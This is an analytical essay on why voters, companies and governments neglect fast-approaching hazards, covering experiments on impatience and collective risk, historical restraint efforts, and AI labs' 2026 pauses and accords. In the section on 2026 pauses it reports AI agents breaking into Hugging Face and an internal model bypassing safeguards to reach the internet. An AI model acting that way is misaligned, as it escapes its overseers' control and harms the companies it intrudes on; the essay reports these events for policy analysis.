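The form of the spending mattered more than its timing. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and money for work such as clearing debris won none. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared protection and only 0.4% goes to individuals, so the county data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them. Voters who prefer direct payments to shared protection may be selfish or badly informed rather than impatient.

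Attention seems to matter too. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, though experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. Even in Orange County, which most of the work would not protect, 56% voted for it. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called it their top concern. The two polls used different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but a stable discount factor could not explain a large drop in under two years, because the next hurricane was no further away in 2008 than in 2006.

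Other researchers dispute that voters are indifferent to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 study, argues that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, and that this belief is wrong. People may tell a researcher that they support prevention and then ignore it when they vote. But if the brief is right, some politicians neglect prevention because they have misjudged their voters.

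### Impatience or mistrust

Someone who turns down a future benefit may not care about the future, or may not believe that the benefit will arrive. Election results can't separate these reasons, so Jacobs and Matthews (2012) ran an experiment, reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* In 2008 they told a sample of Americans that the Social Security pension system would run short of money. They described a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some participants read that the crisis would come in five years, and others read forty.

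Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was further off. But participants discounted the later benefit only if they had little trust in government. Those who trusted it supported the reform about equally at either date. The delay also mattered less when the researchers assured participants that the reform involved only routine accounting and that officials could easily manage it.

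This mistrust is reasonable. A government that collects extra money for pensions today can spend it on something else in ten years, and a longer wait gives more governments the chance to do so. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a government breaks the promise. The benefit has an 86% chance of surviving for five years but only a 30% chance of surviving for forty. A perfectly patient voter would therefore value a benefit due in forty years at about a third of one due in five, and an economist who looked only at the vote might mistake the voter's mistrust for a high discount rate.

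*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an early draft of the study, gives more detail about the first 1,067 participants. Some were offered larger benefits in return for a longer wait, which ought to persuade anyone who is merely impatient, but the offer made no detectable difference. Moving the crisis from forty years away to five raised willingness to pay by about 18 points on a 100-point scale among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, but had no detectable effect among the rest.

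The draft also gives reasons for caution. The effect of timing varied with answers to the question about wasted money, but not with a standard measure of general trust in government. Even then, the result was clear only when participants said whether they would be willing to pay. Researchers who try several measures are more likely to find a pattern by chance. The study also could not assign people to trust the government, so trusting participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. The published article added a second round of interviews and reached the same conclusion. It also found no sign that trusting participants had paid less attention to the dates.

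Even the shorter delay did not make the reform popular. Across all versions in the first round, about 59% of participants opposed it. A deadline five years away may therefore be too weak a reason to accept a tax rise, at least when people doubt what the government will do with the money.

In later experiments, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the law reserved the money for those purposes in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, conclude that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make promises credible. These results fit the earlier story of the mayors, in which voters rejected flood barriers because they could not tell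 an honest builder from a corrupt one.

Pure impatience probably still plays some part. In the experiment reported in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, people compared policies that differed in several ways at once and showed a slight preference for quicker rewards. But a slight preference cannot explain why a country would refuse protection against a harm three years away when that protection is worth several times its cost.

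### Groups in the laboratory

A group can behave impatiently even if its members are not especially impatient. Jackson and Yariv tested this in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), where participants acting as planners chose streams of payments for other people whose discount factors differed. About three-quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Roughly a third chose as if they were only adding up everyone's benefits. The rest also seemed to care how evenly the benefits were shared.

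Given the theorem on group impatience, we would expect this from someone who tries to be fair to both patient and impatient people. But the experiment shows only that the bias occurs, not that it is strong enough to block a very worthwhile measure.

In a second experiment, reported in "Cooperating with the Future" (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested whether people would leave anything for those who came after them. They gave a group of five people a shared pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the five took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later groups could neither reward nor punish earlier ones, so a selfish person had no reason to hold back.

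When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource. Most participants did not behave selfishly, but a minority took far too much and caused most of the damage. If four people each take a fair 10 and the fifth takes 20, they take 60 in total, which destroys the resource.

Hauser and his colleagues then let each group vote, and everyone received the median, the third-highest of the five votes. The groups now consistently preserved the pool. If three people vote for 10 and two vote for 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills.

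The decision rule can greatly affect whether a shared pool survives, even when people's concern for the future stays the same. As a simplified example, suppose that 70% of people want to take 10 and the other 30% want to take 20. If individuals decide, the pool survives only when all five group members want 10, which happens about 17% of the time. If the median vote decides, it survives whenever at least three want 10, which happens about 84% of the time.

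Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. But when some members of the group could ignore the vote, the resource did not survive.

Neither experiment can show how a national government would behave. The stakes were small, and the participants had no parties, lobbyists or elections to think about. Hauser's groups also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool collapsed, whereas nobody knows the equivalent limit for a new technology. His participants gave up some money immediately to help strangers who would play later, so the game tested generosity towards successors more than patience over years. The game does show that a group can ruin its future even though most members want to protect it.

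### Whether younger voters look further ahead

If voters neglected the future because they had few years left to live, younger voters should be more farsighted, and giving them more power should help. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* reviews the evidence and finds no stable link between age and patience. Of the studies it cites on how people value later rewards, five found that people become less patient with age, six found that they become more patient, and three found no relationship. Many used delays of less than a year, which is too short for life expectancy to matter much, but the few with delays of ten years or more also had conflicting results.

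Votes on real policies give the idea slightly more support. A study of 305 Swiss referendums found that a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for environmental protection. Age also predicted votes on schools, unemployment benefits and retirement, but these issues mostly set the present interests of the young against those of the old. In the Social Security experiment, age had no discernible effect on how people judged the long-term reform.

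Age should matter even less for fast hazards. Most 70-year-olds can expect to be alive in three years, so they have a selfish reason to prevent a disaster due by then.

### What survival is worth to a selfish person

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, leaves out concern for future generations, which often dominates arguments about human extinction. Jones began with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

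At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to one person. This is more than the yearly output of the American economy per person. If the danger were spread over twenty years, it could justify spending about 5% of national output each year, provided that the spending removed the risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

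He then built a model in which people give up some consumption to reduce the risk. In most of the cases he considered, it was worth spending at least 1% of national output each year, even if people placed no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion.

Even a fairly impatient person who cared about nobody else would want a great deal of protection against AI, if they accepted Jones's assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding a 1% risk of death ten years from now is still worth about $35,000 to one person.

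The most important assumption is that the spending would reduce the risk. A programme that cost $1,000 per person and cut a 1% risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each person before discounting. If it cut that risk by only a thousandth, it would be worth $100 and would waste most of the money. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Jones says the right amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is.

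Critics can also object to the probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can put a meaningful number on it, multiplying an invented 1% by $10 million only makes a guess look precise. The $10 million is also uncertain, because economists estimate it mainly from how people respond to much smaller risks, such as by wanting extra pay for dangerous jobs. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk might not have $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large.

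Jones's calculation is more useful for testing the impatience view than for setting a budget. No country spends close to 1% of its output on making AI safe. Either people think the risk is far below 1%, or they doubt that spending would reduce it, or each expects others to pay. Any of these explains the low spending better than a lack of concern for people born in 2100, since Jones's calculation already gives those people no weight.

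### What American voters said about AI

Exit polls from the American congressional elections of November 2026 might seem to show that voters had begun to demand protection from AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that these issues weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

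But the question combined two different concerns. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and many people object to having one nearby. A voter angry about this month's power bill and a voter afraid of human extinction could have given the same answer. So could someone who wanted more data centres, because the question measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not what they wanted done about it.

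Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those votes are even weaker evidence of concern about the distant future, since people living near a data centre already experience many of its drawbacks. Opposition to data centres and concern about AI development are hard to separate even in individual contests. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

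Both concerns are common when polls ask about them separately. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans were concerned about how much energy AI needs, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46% said they were concerned and 40% said they were not.

A question that names a trade-off tests concern better than one that asks only whether people are worried. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A public that cared only about the present would be unlikely to answer this way. But slower progress is a vaguer sacrifice than a tax rise, and "data security" again adds an everyday concern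 to a larger one. All three polls also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into the systems of real companies, so they may understate how worried people are now.

### What would settle the question

The ideal experiment would describe a measure that people could pay for now and separately vary how soon the harm would strike, how likely it was, and how sure people could be that the measure would go ahead and work. The delays should include one, three and ten years, because we learn little about fast hazards by comparing five years with forty. Participants should also face a real cost, such as giving up part of their payment.

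Researchers would need to measure each participant's patience separately from their doubts about future rewards. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* (Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) warns that standard methods tend to mix the two, since a later reward is usually also less certain.

| What happens to support for the measure | Most likely cause of neglect |
|---|---|
| It falls sharply between one year and three, even when delivery is guaranteed | Impatience |
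| It falls with delay only when delivery is in doubt | Mistrust |
| It is low at every date and rises when people accept that the harm is likely | Doubt about the danger |
| It is high at every date, but governments still don't act | Something other than voters' attitudes |

The first result would revive the impatience view for fast hazards. The evidence from the Social Security experiment makes the second more likely.

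A study of voters would not show whether politicians are the impatient ones. Researchers could test this by comparing retiring legislators with similar colleagues seeking re-election. If both groups gave equal support to protection against a harm three years away, fear of the next election could not be holding it back.

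## Whether rivals can hold back together

Even if voters would accept protection against a near danger, rivalry may stop companies and governments from providing it. People in laboratory games have often kept unenforced promises to hold back, but mainly when they knew exactly where the danger lay.

### Avoiding a shared disaster in the laboratory

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

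Five of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50% risk and none at 10%.

The results at 10% and 50% risk reveal less about cooperation than they seem to. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player ended with €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and only €4 at 90%. Players facing a 10% risk were therefore right not to pursue the target, and those facing 50% gained nothing on average by reaching it. Only the groups facing 90% had a clear common interest in paying, and half of them still failed. Most of these groups missed narrowly, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes as the worst possible result, since the players had paid and could still lose the rest of their money.

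*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, although determined free riders ignored these messages.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about the danger they faced. Each of ten students could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

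Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups bought 77 chips on average instead of 151, and nine of the ten made the loss certain.

A player who knows that the threshold is 150 chips and expects the other nine players to buy 135 between them will buy the remaining 15, because they cost her €6 and save her €15. She has the same reason to buy them if the loss is uncertain but averages €15.

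Uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so a player who buys an expensive chip for €1 gets back only 20 cents. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so they would all be better off if everybody bought more, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

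If R is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, an expensive chip is worth buying for the player who pays for it only if

15/R + 0.05 > 1

which means that R must be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on either side of that line.

| Where the threshold might lie | Width of the range | Groups, out of ten, that were certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least as much as they pledged |
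|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was only 10 chips wider, every group met disaster.

Promises were a poor guide to what people would do. In the 2012 experiment, players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than those who did, but contributed about half as much.

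Better science could in principle restore cooperation, but it would have to be very precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) told groups that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then unexpectedly gave some of them a narrower range halfway through. A range of $84 to $156 did not restore cooperation, while a range of $108 to $132 helped, though not reliably.

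Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would become impossible to control, or whether there is a single such level. A company that delays its next model therefore reduces the danger by some small, unknown amount, and most of the benefit goes to other people. On this evidence, researchers would do more to help rivals cooperate by finding out where the danger begins than by estimating more precisely how bad it would be.

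Cooperation could withstand more uncertainty, however, if the potential loss were much larger. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, buying expensive chips would be worthwhile whenever the range of possible thresholds was narrower than about 158, so even players who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 would have reason to cooperate. Executives who really believe that a mistake could kill everyone, including themselves, may not need to know the threshold very precisely to hold back.

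The real situation is harder than the game in one respect, because one reckless developer might cross the threshold however careful the others were, whereas in the game all the players' chips were added together. It is also easier in some ways, because a handful of AI companies watch each other for years, while the students met only once and played anonymously.

### Three attempts at restraint

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors to look for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

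The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side asked the other to take a step that would leave it exposed if its rival cheated. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Scientists had more success in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until people understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on how risky an experiment seemed, and kept a few experiments off limits. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the scientists it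 funded.

The moratorium had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them. Scientists get credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Waiting delayed their work by some months but cost them almost no money, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. However, the moratorium could not stop anyone who wanted to work in secret. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a hidden programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons.

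The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to restrain governments and businesses with money at stake. Signatories agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs over roughly a decade, and later agreed to phase them out. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they were developing substitutes. Countries reported what they produced and traded, and scientists could check the total by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 such measurements exposed illegal production, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

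The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg think this is why it worked. When a country loses more trade by staying out than it saves by free riding, it wants to join, provided it expects others to join too. The negotiators had turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without needing to know how much damage the ozone layer could take.

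| | Baruch Plan | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to hold back | Two great powers | A small scientific community | Many countries, few producers | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Could rivals detect cheating? | Only with inspectors on the spot | Usually, through publications | Yes, through records and air samples | Not reliably |
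| Cost of restraint | Military power or security | Months of research | Modest, with substitutes on the way | Revenue and perhaps a technical lead |
| Speed | Three years to a second nuclear power | New experiments within months | Damage over decades | New models within months |
| Outcome | Failed | Held | Held | Undecided |

The Baruch Plan failed even though it involved few rivals, while the moratorium succeeded in a fast-moving field. In the two successes, restraint required less sacrifice and was easier to verify than in the failure. Because these two differences occurred together, the three cases can't show which mattered more. People also remember these cases partly because their outcomes were so clear.

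On both counts, restraining AI looks uncomfortably like the problem the Baruch Plan tried to solve. But most of the leading AI developers answer to one government, while Baruch and his Soviet counterparts had no authority above them.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from a company that is willing to be careful but does not want to fall behind its rivals.

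In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies went further and signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Dario Amodei signed it and his company endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed. Critics called the letter naive about China, or a way to get regulation that suited the companies, and pointed out that the companies could stop work without asking anyone.

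After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

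A longer interruption followed within weeks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

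The most prominent call for joint restraint, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came between those two pauses. It called for slowing down because AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. Amodei said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought current models could teach them enough to make an extra year or two useful.

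Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support.

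Amodei's rivals were unusually friendly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already raised with his staff the idea of a joint voluntary pause. Altman now promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right but gave no details, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Altman also said that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. However, he did not use "pacing" to mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that progress "has been rapid and will continue to be".

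ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Competition continued after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Days later, The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* cited three unnamed sources who said the company was considering a new model to counter Astra. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by one payments company, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay.

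### Agreements between companies and between countries

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI. An honest auditor could still give rivals the confidence in each other that they need to cooperate in an assurance game.

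A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident hotline. But the two countries have not announced any limit on what either will build, or any way to verify that a limit is being kept. A hotline may stop an accident from becoming a war, though it does not give either country evidence that the other is holding back.

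OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common international measurements and reporting of incidents. These would begin to provide the verification that the Baruch Plan lacked, if the companies and governments that matter adopted them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing systems to protect its models from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

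Scripps News reported that Anthropic had separately held back the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by January.

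Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. He said American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. But if a danger doubled every four months, six weeks would be only about a third of the doubling time, and the danger would grow by only about 27%.

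No rival appears to have matched it. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. They announced no new delay, but said OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They argued that without shared standards, a company that slows down cannot tell whether others are doing the same.

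That is a fair description of an assurance problem, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

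### Too small, or too convenient

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's delay is that nobody outside the company can confirm it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training begins. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share sale documents on 26 October. After the shares began trading on 19 November, the same delay was presented as an example of responsibility.

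The post adds that Anthropic kept releasing the products customers pay for, including two new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the post acknowledges that this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also acknowledges that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement to investors would be illegal.

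Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thinks that even its best practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. A company that tries to set a good example by leading the race also makes its rivals go faster. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

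Amodei argues that good practices spread between companies. He writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies usually become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety, but he does not think the public should rely on companies to regulate themselves. Altman tells those who fear what they would lose by holding back that competitive pressure can never justify recklessness.

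Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused. The two statements are compatible if he thinks his competitors would never all pause, but Mowshowitz is right to want a clearer answer. If Amodei would dislike even a pause that included everyone, better verification would not persuade him to join one.

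### Which race the companies are in

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone. Neither of the two race games explains this, because in both a developer does worse by being careful while its rival rushes.

The most likely explanation is that a company has its own reasons to be careful. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, hostile laws and resignations, and if a thief copied a model, Anthropic would lose its lead. OpenAI stopped training just after its agents had escaped its control, which a company without competitors might also have done. These pauses show that holding back does not always put a company at a disadvantage, but they are weak evidence that rivals can cooperate.

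The promises about evaluators are better evidence. Anthropic moved first, and OpenAI followed within days even though it faced no penalty for refusing, as a player in an assurance game would. But the promises required little sacrifice, and the reports of incomplete access bring to mind the students who pledged generously when they did not know the threshold and then paid less than they had pledged.

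The assurance game therefore describes the situation in 2026 somewhat better than the prisoner's dilemma, though the players trust each other too little to make large sacrifices together. Anthropic's delay, which no rival matched, is at most weak evidence against this. A rival that cannot verify a pause has little reason to follow it in either game, and six weeks gave the others little time to respond.

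A pause long enough for a company to lose its lead could still be a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival could gain more by carrying on with each month that passes. Nobody will know whether it is until one company has stopped for several months, outsiders have confirmed it, and a competitor has had the chance to take advantage. If Anthropic extends its delay beyond January and lets its evaluators publish what they see, OpenAI's next training run will be much better evidence than anything either company has said so far.

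## Whether warnings bring action in time

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it while the danger is still easy to control. Those who blame slow institutions and those who defend waiting disagree about how often that happens. The best way to test this would be to list every past warning, true or false, and record what happened next, but nobody seems to have done so. Researchers have instead collected warnings that societies ignored and, separately, alarms that critics called false.

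### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment. The agency chose hazards that scientists understood well by then, and asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, and what resulted from their action or inaction. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote about the gases that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole.

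Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later, a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the claim. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced the world's first dust controls in 1931, after a study found lung disease in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Inspectors then brought only two prosecutions in 37 years. New rules followed in 1969, and in 1998 the government decided to ban white asbestos.

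Britain took 33, 71 or 100 years to respond to warnings about asbestos, depending on which measure counts as the first effective one. One of the longer figures is fairer, because hardly anyone enforced the 1931 rules. By the late 1990s, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

Another of the fourteen histories, on the cattle disease BSE, involves a faster hazard. British government vets identified the disease in November 1986, and ministers banned the feed that was spreading it twenty months later, in July 1988, which was quick compared with the response to asbestos. But the banned material kept getting into cattle feed, and tens of thousands of animals born after the ban fell ill. Ministers took effective action only in 1996, after scientists had linked BSE to a fatal brain disease in people. By then, nearly ten years had passed since vets identified the disease.

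Both hazards had a long delay between exposure and illness, which makes it hard to learn from small failures. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear. A researcher in 1955 could not tell whether the cleaner factories were safe, because too few people had worked in them for long enough. By the time the evidence came in, conditions would have changed again, and the same doubt would apply to the new conditions.

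The agency contrasts this with cholera, which makes people ill within hours or days. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow advised the authorities to remove the handle from a water pump in Broad Street, and they did so the next day. Most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease, but removing the handle was easy to do and to reverse. The outbreak was already declining, so the action probably saved fewer lives than the legend implies. Snow had first published his theory five years earlier.

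### Why a list of failures has no failure rate

*Late lessons* is good evidence that societies can ignore a clear warning for decades. It can't be used to estimate how often they do, because the agency included only hazards that governments had once wrongly treated as harmless.

Suppose one government receives 40 true warnings and acts in time on 30 of them, while another receives 12 and acts in time on only two. Each responds late ten times, but the first fails on a quarter of its true warnings and the second on five-sixths. A history that covered only the late responses would not show this difference, because calculating the failure rate also requires counting the successes.

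Successful warnings are also hard to recognise, because if people act early enough, the harm does not occur and the warning may look false. Companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers from failing at the start of 2000. Few computers failed, and people still disagree about whether the money was wasted. The agency mentions this case as a possible false alarm.

The agency looked for precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary by asking industry representatives for examples. They pointed to an American publication that listed about 25. The agency invited them to submit the strongest half-dozen but received no suitable case. This may mean that false alarms are rare, or that the representatives had little interest in writing an unpaid chapter for a book about the value of precaution.

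### Counting the false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation, and concluded that only four clearly were. These were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the reaction to a disease of American maize. In other cases, the risk turned out to be real, scientists had not settled the question, nobody had regulated the supposed danger, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the regulation had replaced one risk with another.

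Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in the second volume of *Late lessons*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. A summary on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb cites the 88 cases and the four false alarms to support the claim that precaution is nearly always beneficial.

That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of precautionary measures. Whether four mistakes is a good record depends on whether governments took ten such measures or a thousand. The study does show that critics of precaution often choose bad examples.

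The researchers' method of sorting cases also kept the count of false alarms low. They did not count cases in which the science is unsettled, though some may still turn out to be false alarms. They also did not count cases in which precaution replaced one risk with another, the problem Sunstein emphasised, or warnings that governments ignored and that proved false, which defenders of waiting would regard as their best evidence. Tickner had written in support of the precautionary principle before he judged the cases, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise.

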